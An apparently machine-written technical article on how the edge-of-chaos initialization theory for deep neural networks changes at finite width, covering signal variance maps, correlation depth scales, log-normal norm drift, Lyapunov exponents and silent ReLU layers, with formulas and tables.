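# Does the edge-of-chaos theory hold for narrow and shallow neural networks?

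## What does the theory predict for an infinitely wide network?

An artificial neural network is a function made of layers of simple units, and training adjusts its numerical parameters, usually from random starting values, until its outputs fit the data. The spread of the starting values matters in a deep network because a signal passes through many layers, each of which can stretch or shrink it. At the edge of chaos, the starting values are balanced so that a small difference between two inputs keeps its size from layer to layer. If the random weights are smaller, different inputs grow more alike with each layer until the output hardly depends on the input. If they are larger, nearly identical inputs drift apart until their outputs have little to do with each other.

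The edge-of-chaos theory uses mean-field theory, a method from physics that replaces an average over many parts with its expected value. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, 2016) found the transition between order and chaos in deep random networks. *Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) worked out how far signals and gradients can travel through such networks. The method is exact when every layer has infinitely many neurons. Real layers have tens to thousands, so whether the predictions hold for them depends on which steps of the derivation require infinite width.

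### The network and its random start

In a fully connected network every neuron receives the outputs of all neurons in the layer before. Take L hidden layers of N neurons each; N is the width and L the depth. Neuron i of layer ℓ+1 first forms a weighted sum, its pre-activation:

z_i^(ℓ+1) = Σ_j W_ij φ(z_j^(ℓ)) + b_i

Training adjusts the weights W_ij and the biases b_i. The activation function φ is nonlinear; without it, the network would be a single linear map. Tanh is S-shaped, with outputs between −1 and 1, and is nearly a straight line close to zero. ReLU passes positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Leaky ReLU instead multiplies negative numbers by a small slope α, often 0.01.

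The weights and biases start as independent Gaussian random numbers with mean zero. Each weight has variance σ_w²/N, where N is the network's width, and each bias has variance σ_b². Dividing by N keeps each neuron's summed input about the same size at any width. Once the activation function is chosen, σ_w² and σ_b² are the theory's only free parameters.

Practical rules for σ_w² predate the theory and are based on a single input. He et al. (2015) derived the rule for ReLU in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*. With zero biases, the variance of a pre-activation equals σ_w² times the mean square of the previous layer's outputs. ReLU zeroes the negative half of a symmetric signal, so that mean square is half the previous variance, and the variance stays constant across layers only if σ_w² = 2. The same argument gives σ_w² = 2/(1 + α²) for leaky ReLU with slope α for negative inputs. Setting α =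 1 makes the function linear and gives σ_w² = 1, which practitioners call LeCun's rule and often use for tanh.

A small error in σ_w² compounds with depth, because a factor of β per layer becomes β^L after L layers. In a ReLU network initialized with σ_w² = 1, the signal shrinks by a factor of √2 at every layer, or about 33,000 over 30 layers. He and colleagues found that a 30-layer image-recognition network learned when initialized with σ_w² = 2 but stalled completely under the older rule, σ_w² = 1.

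### One input: the variance map

Write q_ℓ for the mean square of the pre-activations in layer ℓ, the size of the signal there. To find q_{ℓ+1}, hold the numbers in layer ℓ fixed and let only the next weights and biases be random. Each new pre-activation is then a sum of independent Gaussian terms with mean zero, so it is itself Gaussian. The cross terms between different weights average to zero, which leaves the variance

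σ_w² · (1/N) Σ_j φ(z_j)² + σ_b².

Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, points out that this formula is exact at any width. Infinity enters in the next step. The pre-activations z_j are themselves Gaussian with variance q_ℓ, and over infinitely many neurons the average of φ(z_j)² equals its expectation. The result is the variance map,

q_{ℓ+1} = σ_w² V(q_ℓ) + σ_b²,  with V(q) = E[φ(√q ζ)²],

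where ζ is a standard Gaussian number (mean 0, variance 1) and E denotes the expectation.

Repeating the map drives the signal to a fixed point, q*. In a tanh network without biases, every input shrinks to zero if σ_w² is below 1. If σ_w² is above 1, small signals grow and large ones shrink until they reach a positive q*. Any bias variance above zero gives a single positive q*, because each layer adds fresh bias, which keeps the signal from dying out. The value of q* also determines how nonlinear the network is. When q* is far below 1, the network is nearly linear because tanh is almost straight for small inputs. As q* nears 1, inputs reach the range where tanh curves and saturates.

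A signal that starts away from q* approaches it exponentially. Expanding the map around q*, Schoenholz and colleagues found that each layer multiplies the remaining gap by χ₁ + σ_w² E[φφ″], where χ₁ is the growth factor from the next map and φ″ is the second derivative of φ. They defined the depth scale ξ_q as −1 divided by the logarithm of that factor. For tanh, φ and φ″ have opposite signs, so the factor stays below 1 even when χ₁ = 1, and ξ_q is short over most of the plane. Poole and colleagues calculated that the signal often settles within four layers, and simulated networks with 1,000 neurons per layer closely followed the predicted curve.

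### Two inputs: the correlation map

Now send two inputs through the same network. They meet the same weights and the same biases, so their pre-activations are correlated Gaussians. Let C_ℓ be their correlation at layer ℓ: it is 1 for identical signals and 0 for unrelated ones. Once both signals have reached the size q*, the argument of the previous section gives

C_{ℓ+1} = ( σ_w² E[φ(u) φ(u′)] + σ_b² ) / q*,

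where u and u′ are Gaussian with variance q* and correlation C_ℓ. Identical inputs stay identical, so C = 1 is always a fixed point of this map. Whether it attracts or repels nearby pairs depends on the slope of the map there. Differentiating the expectation with respect to the correlation moves a derivative onto each φ, and at C = 1, where u = u′, the slope is

χ₁ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* ζ)²].

χ₁ is also the factor by which one layer multiplies a small squared distance between two inputs. When the pre-activations of a layer change slightly, the activation function scales the change at each neuron by its local slope φ′. The random weights then mix the results and scale their mean square by σ_w².

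In the ordered phase, where χ₁ is below 1, the distance shrinks at every layer and every pair of inputs ends at C = 1. In the chaotic phase, where χ₁ is above 1, nearby inputs separate and the correlation settles at some C* below 1. Poole and colleagues explain C* as a balance between the shared biases, which pull the two signals together, and the strong weights and nonlinearity, which pull them apart. At large σ_w² the effect of the weights dominates and C* falls to 0.

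In the chaotic phase C* depends on σ_w² and σ_b² but not on the inputs, so a deep chaotic network gives every pair of distinct inputs the same similarity and, like a deep ordered one, loses the information about how similar they were. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019), in *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training*, describe the limit of infinite width and depth, where an ordered network computes a constant and a chaotic one computes a function that is discontinuous everywhere.

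### The critical line and the critical point

The condition χ₁ = 1 separates the phases. Caesar writes the resulting line in closed form, with the steady signal as the coordinate along it:

σ_w² = 1/P(q*),  σ_b² = q* − V(q*)/P(q*),  with P(q) = E[φ′(√q ζ)²].

For tanh, this line, the mean-field edge of chaos, starts at σ_w² = 1 and σ_b² = 0, where the steady signal q* is 0 and the network is linear. Along the line, σ_w², σ_b² and q* increase together. At a given bias variance, the network is in the ordered phase if the weight variance is below the line and in the chaotic phase if it is above.

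The standard initialization rules fall in different places on this map. LeCun's rule with zero bias sits exactly at the start of the line for tanh, where the signal size fades slowly, as 1/(2ℓ). He's rule, with σ_w² = 2 and zero bias, puts a tanh network in the chaotic phase. The default in the PyTorch library, which Caesar lists as σ_w² = 1/3, lies deep in the ordered phase. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so χ₁ is at most 1/3 there, and 32 layers shrink a small squared distance by a factor of at least 10¹⁵.

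ReLU has a critical point instead of a critical line because it has no natural scale, meaning that doubling the input doubles the output. Its mean square is V(q) = q/2 and its slope average is P = 1/2 for any signal size, so χ₁ = σ_w²/2 and criticality requires σ_w² = 2. The variance map is then q_{ℓ+1} = q_ℓ + σ_b², so any positive bias variance makes the signal grow without limit, which leaves only σ_b² = 0. Hayou and colleagues proved this for the whole ReLU family, whose critical point is (σ_w², σ_b²) = (2/(1 + α²), 0). They call it a weak edge of chaos because the signal keeps its initial size and there is no single q*. The point coincides with He's rule, which was derived by considering a single input.

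According to Caesar, an activation function that is nonzero at zero, such as the sigmoid, has no critical point with a permissible bias variance, and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, has a line on which the steady signal is unstable at small q*.

### How far a signal travels

Away from the critical line the correlation approaches its limit exponentially. Close to C* each layer multiplies the remaining gap by the slope of the correlation map at that point, so the gap after ℓ layers falls as e^(−ℓ/ξ_c), with

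ξ_c = −1 / ln( σ_w² E[φ′(u) φ′(u′)] ),

where u and u′ now have correlation C*. Schoenholz and colleagues call ξ_c the depth scale for correlations. In the ordered phase C* = 1 and the formula becomes ξ_c = −1/ln χ₁. With χ₁ = 0.9 the correlation depth is about 9.5 layers, with 0.99 it is about 100, and as χ₁ approaches 1 the logarithm goes to zero and ξ_c to infinity. From the chaotic side the limit is the same. As the line comes nearer C* rises to 1, the slope at C* rises to 1 with it, and ξ_c again diverges. The signal size does not share this behaviour, since ξ_q stays finite everywhere on the tanh line except at its linear end.

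Schoenholz and colleagues checked the formulas by iterating the two maps for weight variances from 0.1 to 3 and bias variances from 0.01 to 0.3 and fitting exponentials to the results. The fitted depths agreed well with the predicted ones, including the divergence. This supports the expansion around the fixed points but doesn't test the maps, because the iteration already assumes infinite width. They inferred that a network can learn only if its depth is not much larger than ξ_c, and their first training runs supported this.

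In the infinite-width calculation, any amount of dropout, a training technique that silences random neurons, removes the divergence of ξ_c. Dropout silences different neurons for two copies of the same input, so the copies stop being identical. C = 1 is then no longer a fixed point, and ξ_c stays finite for every choice of variances.

### Gradients on the way back

Training uses gradients, which measure how the error changes with each parameter. Backpropagation computes them from the last layer to the first, using the same weights and slopes φ′ that act on a small difference in the forward pass. Schoenholz and colleagues found that each layer also multiplies the mean squared gradient by χ₁, so at layer ℓ it is χ₁^(L−ℓ) times its value at layer L. Gradients therefore vanish in the ordered phase. With χ₁ = 0.9, the squared gradient 100 layers below the output is about 0.00003 of its value at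 the output. Gradients explode in the chaotic phase, where χ₁ = 1.1 multiplies the squared gradient by nearly 14,000 over the same distance. The squared gradient keeps its size at any depth only when χ₁ = 1.

Their derivation approximates the weights in the backward pass as independent of those in the forward pass, and the signal as equal to q* at every layer. They tested the predictions by measuring gradients in random tanh networks of 240 layers and width 300 on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with σ_w² between 1 and 4. The gradients grew or shrank exponentially over many orders of magnitude, at close to the predicted rates. Near the critical point the measurements differed from the predictions, which Schoenholz and colleagues attributed mainly to finite size.

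The match between the forward and backward directions does not depend on infinite width. Caesar derives an exact result for networks of every width from the fact that a weight matrix changes the length of a random vector just as its transpose does. If a gradient starts in a random direction at the output, its squared size varies across random networks exactly as the squared distance between two nearby inputs does during the forward pass. Finite width therefore affects such gradients and small distances in the same way.

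### The slow loss on the critical line

An infinite ξ_c does not mean that correlations survive for ever. It means only that the loss is no longer exponential. Write ε = 1 − C for the decorrelation of two inputs, which is zero when they are identical. Expanding the correlation map around C = 1 to second order gives

ε_{ℓ+1} = χ₁ ε_ℓ − κ ε_ℓ²,  with κ = ½ σ_w² q* E[φ″(√q* ζ)²].

The quadratic term comes from the curvature of the activation function. On the critical line χ₁ = 1 and it is the only thing that changes ε. Its effect per layer is small, so one may treat depth as continuous: dε/dℓ = −κε², or equivalently d(1/ε)/dℓ = κ. The reciprocal of ε grows by κ at every layer, and

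ε_ℓ = ε₀ / (1 + κ ε₀ ℓ).

Once κε₀ℓ is much larger than 1, this tends to 1/(κℓ) regardless of ε₀. Pairs of inputs that began with different similarities end up nearly equally similar, and the compression rate κ determines how quickly this happens. Hayou and colleagues proved the 1/ℓ law for a broad class of smooth activation functions, and their constant β_q is 1/κ.

Tamai, Okubo and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks*, give a critical point of tanh that serves as an example: σ_w² ≈ 1.95 and σ_b² = 0.09, with κ ≈ 0.233. Solving the fixed-point equation there gives a steady signal q* of about 0.76, well into the curved part of tanh. Each layer removes more than half of any gap between the signal size and q*, so the size settles within a handful of layers. The formula then gives these decorrelations:

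| Start ε₀ | After 10 layers | After 100 layers | After 1,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.039 | 0.0042 |
| 0.1 | 0.081 | 0.030 | 0.0041 |
| 0.01 | 0.0098 | 0.0081 | 0.0030 |

A pair that starts at ε₀ = 0.5 has about 0.04 left after 100 layers. In an ordered network with χ₁ = 0.9, the same pair would retain at most 0.000013. The first two rows also show compression, as a fivefold difference in starting values shrinks to a ratio of 1.3 by layer 100 and almost disappears by layer 1,000. Very similar pairs lose little until much later, because the loss sets in only after about 1/(κε₀) layers, which is 9 layers for ε₀ = 0.5 and over 400 for ε₀ = 0.01.

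The rate of compression therefore also depends on where a network sits on the critical line. For tanh at small signals, κ is about 2q*², so moving towards the linear end slows the compression arbitrarily but also makes the network nearly linear. ReLU has only one critical point, so it cannot be adjusted this way. Its kink changes the quadratic term to one in ε^(3/2), and Hayou and colleagues proved that at the critical point the decorrelation falls as 9π²/(2ℓ²). That leaves about 0.004 after 100 layers, a tenth of the tanh value.

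### Where infinity enters

With Gaussian weights, the forward-pass theory requires infinite width only to replace an average over N neurons with its expectation. With other weight distributions, such as a uniform one, it also requires infinite width to make the pre-activations Gaussian. This replacement of the average makes q_ℓ and C_ℓ the same for every random network, so a typical network behaves like the average over many.

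Depth enters separately. Several results describe where the maps end up after many layers, or assume that the signal has already settled.

| Result | Use of infinite width | Use of great depth |
|---|---|---|
| Variance map | Expectation for the average of φ² | None |
| Correlation map at fixed q* | Expectation for the average of φ(z)φ(z′) | Both signals have settled, after several ξ_q |
| Growth factor χ₁ | Expectation for the average of φ′² | The signal has settled |
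| Ordered and chaotic phase, C* | Inherited from the correlation map | The phases are limits as ℓ goes to infinity |
| Depth scales ξ_q and ξ_c | Inherited from the two maps | The gap to the fixed point is already small |
| Gradient factor χ₁ per layer | Expectation, and independent backward weights | The signal has settled |
| ε₀/(1 + κε₀ℓ) | Inherited from the correlation map | The signal has settled; the limit 1/(κℓ) also needs κε₀ℓ far above 1 |

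The order of the two limits also matters. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017) takes the layer widths to infinity one after another, starting from the input, and derives the same recursions as Poole and colleagues. Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026), in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, call the corresponding regime the sequential limit, in which width goes to infinity before depth, so the network stays far wider than it is deep. At finite width, deviations from the infinite-width predictions accumulate with depth, and the aspect ratio L/N (depth divided by width) determines their size. A network 1,000 neurons wide and 10 layers deep has an aspect ratio of 0.01, and one 64 wide and 96 deep has 1.5.

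## Why does the signal shrink in a typical narrow network?

At finite width, the signal size varies from one random network to the next. Under the standard rules for the weight variance, the signal from a single input shrinks in most narrow networks, although its average size over all of them stays constant.

### A product of random factors

Take a network without biases, and write Q_ℓ for the variance of the pre-activations in layer ℓ of one particular network, given the layer before. At infinite width Q_ℓ equals q_ℓ. Each pre-activation z_j is √Q_ℓ times a standard Gaussian number ζ_j, and the N numbers ζ_j are independent. Linear, ReLU and leaky ReLU activations are scale-free, so √Q_ℓ comes out of the activation function as a common factor. The exact formula for one layer then reads

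Q_{ℓ+1} = Q_ℓ × (σ_w²/N) Σ_j φ(ζ_j)².

The factor that multiplies Q_ℓ depends only on newly drawn Gaussian numbers, so the factors of different layers are independent and have the same distribution. He's rule makes their average equal to 1, and mean-field theory treats each factor as exactly 1.

After L layers the signal is its starting size times L random factors, and such a product, unlike a sum, is usually below its average. Caesar illustrates this with a network in which each layer multiplies the signal by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. Two layers have four equally likely outcomes of 1.21, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.81. Their average is 1, but three of the four are below 1. After 100 layers the average is still 1, but the median is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, and the signal has shrunk in 69% of the networks. After 1,000 layers the median is 0.007. Only about 5% of the networks then have a signal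 above its starting size, and these few keep the average at 1.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Each layer adds a random step to ln Q, so ln Q follows a random walk whose drift is the average step. In the example the drift is ½(ln 1.1 + ln 0.9), or about −0.005 per layer. The typical value of the signal, defined as the exponential of the average of ln Q, lies near the median and changes by a factor of e^(drift) in every layer, regardless of how the mean changes. Training a network uses one random draw of the initial weights, so the signal will most likely be near the typical value.

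The drift is negative because the logarithm curves downwards: a 10% gain adds 0.095 to it and a 10% loss takes away 0.105. If a factor is 1 + ε, where ε is small and averages to zero, then

E[ln(1 + ε)] ≈ −½ Var(ε).

So when the weight variance preserves the mean squared norm, the drift is minus half the relative variance of one layer's factor.

### The drift per layer

In a linear network φ(ζ)² is ζ², and the sum of N such squares is a chi-squared variable with N degrees of freedom. Its mean is N and its variance is 2N, so the factor has relative variance 2/N and the log squared norm drifts by about −1/N per layer. The exact drift at σ_w² = 1 is ψ(N/2) − ln(N/2), where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the log-gamma function. For large N this expands to −1/N − 1/(3N²) plus smaller terms.

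Each step also has a variance of about 2/N. Over L independent layers, the drift adds up to −L/N and the variance to 2L/N. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) uses the same linear network to explain why finite-width effects depend on L/N and not on any other combination of depth and width. The lectures follow the norm itself, whose logarithm is half that of the squared norm, and give each step a mean of −1/(4N) and a variance of 1/(4N). Both should be twice as large, since the digamma formula gives −1/(2N) for the mean and the chi-squared variance gives 1/(2N) for the variance. This correction does not change the dependence on L/N.

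For leaky ReLU with slope α, the sign of each pre-activation matters as well as its size. Half of the numbers ζ_j are positive on average and contribute ζ_j², and the others contribute α²ζ_j². One neuron therefore contributes (1 + α²)/2 on average, with a variance of (5 − 2α² + 5α⁴)/4. Dividing the variance by the square of the mean, and by N for the average over the layer, gives a relative variance of C_α/N and a drift of

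−C_α/(2N),  with C_α = (5 − 2α² + 5α⁴)/(1 + α²)².

Setting α = 1 gives C = 2 and the linear network's drift of −1/N. ReLU has α = 0 and C = 5, so its log squared norm drifts 2.5 times as fast as that of a linear network. Averaging over only half as many neurons contributes 4 of the 5, and variation in the number of active neurons contributes the other 1. The usual leaky slope of 0.01 barely reduces C, to 4.999.

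At width 64 and depth 100, a linear network with σ_w² = 1 typically keeps e^(−100/64), or 21%, of its squared signal. A ReLU network with He's rule keeps e^(−250/64), or 2%.

### Log-normal norms and the aspect ratio

The sum of many independent steps is approximately Gaussian, so after many layers the squared norm is approximately log-normal, meaning that its logarithm is Gaussian. With the mean-preserving weight variance,

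ln(Q_L/Q_0) has mean −C L/(2N) and variance C L/N,

and the whole distribution depends on the depth and the width only through the aspect ratio. The average of a log-normal variable exceeds its median by a factor e^(variance/2). Here that factor is e^(CL/(2N)), which exactly offsets the drift and leaves the average at 1.

Hanin and Nica (2018), in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, studied products of random matrices whose number and size grow together. Each factor combines a random weight matrix with a diagonal matrix, which in a ReLU network records which neurons are active. They proved that the norm of a vector multiplied by the product is close to log-normal, both in its distribution and in its moments. The moments need their own proof because rare large values can dominate an average without visibly changing the distribution. The result describes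 how gradients vanish or explode in ReLU networks of finite depth and width.

For ReLU with He's rule, the log-normal law gives these values:

| L/N | Example (width, depth) | Median squared signal, relative to its start | Networks in which the signal grew | Networks that supply half of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,000, 10 | 0.98 | 46% | 41% |
| 0.1 | 1,000, 100 | 0.78 | 36% | 24% |
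| 0.5 | 64, 32 | 0.29 | 21% | 6% |
| 1.5 | 64, 96 | 0.02 | 9% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 32, 96 | 0.0006 | 3% | 0.005% |

At L/N = 0.01, typical and mean values nearly agree, and mean-field theory describes almost every network. At L/N = 1.5, three networks in a thousand contribute half of the average, and each has a squared signal more than 40 times its starting size. A sample of a hundred such networks will probably include none of these, so its average squared norm will decay even though the true average is constant.

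The random walk appeared in the neural network literature before the edge-of-chaos theory did. In *Random Walk Initialization for Training Very Deep Feedforward Networks*, Sussillo and Abbott (2014) followed the gradient backwards through a feedforward network. A recurrent network applies the same matrix repeatedly, so the norm of its gradient can grow or shrink exponentially. A feedforward network applies a different random matrix in each layer, so the logarithm of the gradient norm performs a random walk. Sussillo and Abbott calculated the weight scale that removes the walk's bias in linear and ReLU networks. The walk still has a variance proportional to the depth and inversely proportional to the width, so the log norm typically strays by an amount that grows as the square root of the depth. They therefore recommended wider layers to counter vanishing gradients.

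### Exact growth rates at fixed width

The log-normal law of Hanin and Nica lets width and depth grow together. *Optimal Initialization in Depth* (Kogler, Schwarz and Kittle, 2026) instead fixes the width, however small, and lets the depth go to infinity. It proves a law of large numbers for leaky ReLU networks without biases. If |X_ℓ| is the norm of the outputs of layer ℓ, then (1/ℓ) ln|X_ℓ| converges to a fixed number λ, the Lyapunov exponent, in almost every random network as ℓ grows. λ is the same for every nonzero input. The signal vanishes exponentially if λ is negative and explodes if λ is positive. Because λ is the growth rate of the log norm, the log squared norm has a drift of 2λ per layer.

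They also proved a central limit theorem. The log norm, minus ℓλ and then divided by √ℓ, tends to a Gaussian with a fixed variance. In simulations of networks of width 2 with slope 0.1 and λ = 0, the histograms looked Gaussian after only four layers.

With Gaussian weights, the steps of the walk are independent, so the standard versions of both theorems are enough. With other weights, such as uniform ones, a layer stretches some directions more than others, so each step depends on the signal's incoming direction. Kogler and colleagues therefore split the signal into its direction and its norm. Because leaky ReLU is scale-free, the step in the log norm depends only on the incoming direction and the new weights. Whatever the previous direction, a single layer can send the signal towards any region of directions with at least some minimum probability, so the influence of the starting direction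 decays exponentially. This makes the steps close enough to independent for both theorems to hold. Furstenberg and Kesten had proved the law of large numbers for products of random matrices, without an activation function, in the 1960s.

The proof requires either independent weights with a bounded density that is positive around zero, or weight matrices that are random rotations times a constant. Without positive density around zero, a single growth rate λ may not exist. For example, if all weights are uniform between 0 and some positive number, a signal with only positive entries stays positive, while one with only negative entries stays negative and is multiplied by an extra factor α in every layer, so the two signals grow at different rates.

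For Gaussian weights, Kogler and colleagues found an exact formula:

λ = ln(σ_w/√N) + ∫₀^∞ [e^(−t) − m(t)^N] / (2t) dt,

with m(t) = ½(1 + 2t)^(−1/2) + ½(1 + 2α²t)^(−1/2).

It follows in three steps. Gaussian weights have no preferred direction, so λ equals the average log norm that one layer produces from any input of length 1:

λ = ln(σ_w/√N) + ½ E[ln Σ_j φ(ζ_j)²].

The average of a logarithm is hard to compute directly, so they replaced the logarithm with an integral of exponentials, ln x = ∫₀^∞ (e^(−t) − e^(−xt))/t dt. The exponential of a sum of N independent terms is a product, so its average is m(t)^N, where m(t) is the average for one neuron. Expanding the result for large N gives λ = ½ ln(σ_w²(1 + α²)/2) − C_α/(4N), up to terms of order 1/N². Doubling λ gives the drift found above.

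The next table gives Kogler and colleagues' exponents λ for He's rule at slope 0.1, where σ_w² = 1.98. The fourth column gives e^(100λ), the typical norm left after 100 layers.

| Width N | Exponent λ | Large-N formula −C_α/(4N) | Typical norm after 100 layers | σ_w² at which λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.822 | −0.610 | 2 × 10⁻³⁶ | 10.24 |
| 8 | −0.188 | −0.153 | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.88 |
| 16 | −0.085 | −0.076 | 0.0002 | 2.35 |
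| 32 | −0.040 | −0.038 | 0.018 | 2.15 |
| 64 | −0.020 | −0.019 | 0.14 | 2.06 |
| 128 | −0.010 | −0.010 | 0.38 | 2.02 |
| 1,024 | −0.001 | −0.001 | 0.89 | 1.98 |

The squared norm, which mean-field theory uses, falls by the square of these factors. Over 100 layers, it drops to 0.02 of its initial value at width 64. A network 1,024 neurons wide loses only about a tenth of its norm over the same depth, so He's rule is adequate there. At width 8, almost none of the signal remains, and the large-N formula underestimates λ by about a fifth. The exact formula is worth using below width 16.

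In very narrow networks, λ also depends strongly on the slope α. At width 2, λ falls from −0.82 for slope 0.1 to −1.43 for 0.01 and −2.02 for 0.001. This happens because every pre-activation in a layer is sometimes negative, which multiplies the whole signal by α. The probability of this is 2^(−N) at width N, or ¼ at width 2, so each tenfold cut in the slope lowers λ by about ¼ × ln 10, or 0.58. At width 8 the probability is 1/256, and the same cut lowers λ by only about 0.01.

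### Silent ReLU layers

ReLU is the case α = 0, where a layer outputs only zeros if all its pre-activations are negative. Without biases, all later layers then output zeros too. From that layer on, the logarithm of the norm is minus infinity, and Kogler and colleagues point out that this breaks their law of large numbers. At any fixed width, a deep enough ReLU network almost surely contains such a layer, so no finite λ exists.

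The probability is easy to calculate. Given an active layer before it, every pre-activation is a Gaussian number with mean zero, negative with probability ½, and the N of them are independent. A layer goes silent with probability 2^(−N), and some layer among L does so with probability 1 − (1 − 2^(−N))^L. For 100 layers this gives:

| Width N | Probability that the signal dies within 100 layers |
|---|---|
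| 4 | 0.998 |
| 8 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.09 |
| 16 | 0.0015 |
| 64 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

The weight variance σ_w² does not affect these numbers, because scaling a Gaussian number does not change its sign. No choice of σ_w² can therefore prevent silent layers. The gradient for the affected input also vanishes, since ReLU has slope zero at every neuron of the silent layer. Different inputs can be lost in different layers, so one network may pass some inputs and block others. Random biases would produce a nonzero signal in the next layer, but they would not restore the input, because that signal consists only of biases, which are the same for all inputs.

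Silent layers matter only when the width N is close to or below log₂ L, where L is the depth, but the downward drift matters as soon as N is comparable to L. At width 8 and depth 100, the drift is the larger problem. No layer goes silent in 68% of ReLU networks of this size. In those networks, under He's rule, the log squared norm falls by 0.40 per layer, averaged over the possible numbers of active neurons. The typical norm after 100 layers is then about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so even these networks lose practically all of their signal.

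### Tanh networks

Tanh is not scale-free, so the step in the log norm depends on the signal's size as well as its direction, and the proof of Kogler and colleagues breaks down. They tested the central limit theorem on a million random tanh networks of width 2 with weights of variance 1 (σ_w² = 2). At depths of 1 to 5 and 8 layers, the histograms of ln|X_ℓ|/√ℓ never looked Gaussian. Eight layers are few for judging a limit, but the failure should persist at greater depth. Tanh outputs stay below 1 in absolute value, so the norm at width 2 cannot exceed √2. With σ_w² = 2, a small signal typically grows at this width, so the log norm rises back toward its upper limit each time it falls. Its spread therefore stops growing, while the theorem requires the spread to grow as √ℓ.

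At σ_w² = 1 without biases, by contrast, a tanh signal shrinks for two reasons. The curvature of tanh already makes it fade in mean-field theory, as 1/(2ℓ), and the random walk adds the linear drift of −1/N. Caesar combines them in a recursion for the typical signal,

ln Q_{ℓ+1} = ln(σ_w² V(Q_ℓ)) − (V₄/V² − 1)/(2N),

where V₄ is the mean fourth power of the activation. For small signals the last term is −1/N and V(Q) is close to Q − 2Q². Treating depth as continuous then gives dQ/dℓ = −2Q² − Q/N, with the solution

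Q_ℓ = 1 / [(1/Q_0 + 2N) e^(ℓ/N) − 2N].

At depths well below the width N, the typical signal Q fades as mean-field theory predicts. Beyond about N layers, it falls exponentially with depth ℓ, as e^(−ℓ/N). In a network of width 64 that starts with Q_0 = 1, the typical Q after 96 layers is about 0.0022, while mean-field theory gives 0.0052. After 400 layers, the typical Q is about 0.000015, while mean-field theory gives 0.0012. The mean-field value is therefore accurate to within a factor of about 2 up to 1.5N layers, but is about 80 times too large at 400 layers.

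### The variance that keeps the typical norm

A slightly larger weight variance cancels the drift. In a scale-free network σ_w² adds ln σ_w² to every step, so one only has to choose it such that the average step is zero. For a linear network this gives

σ_c²(N) = (N/2) e^(−ψ(N/2)) ≈ 1 + 1/N,

which is 1.78 at width 2, 1.14 at width 8 and 1.016 at width 64. The same values apply to tanh without biases as long as the signal is small. They remove the exponential loss e^(−ℓ/N) but leave the slow mean-field fade. For leaky ReLU the corrected variance is about 2e^(C_α/(2N))/(1 + α²), and for ReLU about 2e^(5/(2N)), or 2.08 at width 64. The ReLU value describes only networks without a silent layer.

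Caesar traces the correction to a 1984 paper by Cohen and Newman on products of random matrices, and finds that several later authors, including Sussillo and Abbott, derived it again. It has not entered practice, perhaps because at width 64 it changes σ_w² by only 1.6% for tanh and 4% for ReLU. Over 100 ReLU layers, however, a 4% increase per layer multiplies the squared signal by about 50.

The corrected weight variance preserves the typical squared norm but not the mean, because no single variance can preserve both. If the typical squared norm of a ReLU network of width 64 stays constant over 100 layers, its mean grows about 50-fold. The norm also still varies randomly between networks. After 100 layers the log norm has a standard deviation of about 1.4, so in roughly a third of the networks the norm ends up more than four times too large or too small. Kogler and colleagues call the choice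 λ = 0 Lyapunov initialization. To counter the random spread, they also draw on the order of √ℓ random networks before training, for a network of ℓ layers, and keep the one whose average output norm is closest to 1. They use this number because, by the central limit theorem, the spread of the log norm grows as √ℓ, so the chance that a given network ends near the starting norm falls as 1/√ℓ. In their experiments, Lyapunov initialization trained deep, narrow networks that He's rule mostly could not, with or without this selection step.

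In a tanh network with biases, the signal stays near q*, so its norm has no long-run drift to cancel and these corrections don't apply directly. The distance between two inputs, rather than the norm, follows the random walk.

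## Where is the edge of chaos in a network of finite width?

In a network of finite width, the edge of chaos lies at a larger weight variance than mean-field theory gives. Each layer multiplies the distance between two nearby inputs by a random factor, so the distance, like the norm of a single signal, ends up below its average in most networks. Caesar calculated how much the weight variance must increase to keep the typical distance constant. For a tanh network of width N with bias variance σ_b² = 0.05, the increase is about 7.9/N, which raises the critical σ_w² from 1.76 to 1.88 at width 64. Without biases, the increase is larger and shrinks more slowly with width.

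### Two inputs without weight matrices

Send two inputs through the same random network. Let z_j and z_j′ be their pre-activations at neuron j of layer ℓ, and let δ_j = z_j − z_j′ be the difference. As in the variance map, hold layer ℓ fixed, so that the pre-activations of layer ℓ+1 are Gaussian. Both inputs meet the same weights, so the signal z_i and the difference δ_i at one neuron are jointly Gaussian. Different neurons have different weights and biases, so the N pairs (z_i, δ_i) are independent of each other. Three numbers determine their distribution:

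Q_{ℓ+1} = (σ_w²/N) Σ_j φ(z_j)² + σ_b²

D_{ℓ+1} = (σ_w²/N) Σ_j [φ(z_j) − φ(z_j′)]²

K_{ℓ+1} = (σ_w²/N) Σ_j φ(z_j) [φ(z_j) − φ(z_j′)]

Q is the signal size, D is the squared distance between the two inputs, and K is the overlap between the signal and the difference. The bias variance appears only in Q because both inputs receive the same biases, which cancel in the difference.

With Gaussian weights, the three formulas are exact at any width, so Caesar could simulate networks without drawing weight matrices. At each layer, the simulation computes Q, D and K, then draws N new Gaussian pairs with these variances and this covariance to form the next layer. The number of random draws per layer is proportional to N instead of N², which let Caesar follow thousands of networks through 2,000 layers each. The method handles only one pair of inputs at a time, so Caesar had to draw the matrices to study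 many pairs in one network.

### One step of the walk

For two nearby inputs, φ(z_j) − φ(z_j′) is close to φ′(z_j)δ_j. Write δ_j = √D_ℓ η_j, so that each η_j is a standard Gaussian number. The logarithm of the squared distance then changes in one layer by

s_ℓ = ln(D_{ℓ+1}/D_ℓ) = ln σ_w² + ln[ (1/N) Σ_j φ′(z_j)² η_j² ].

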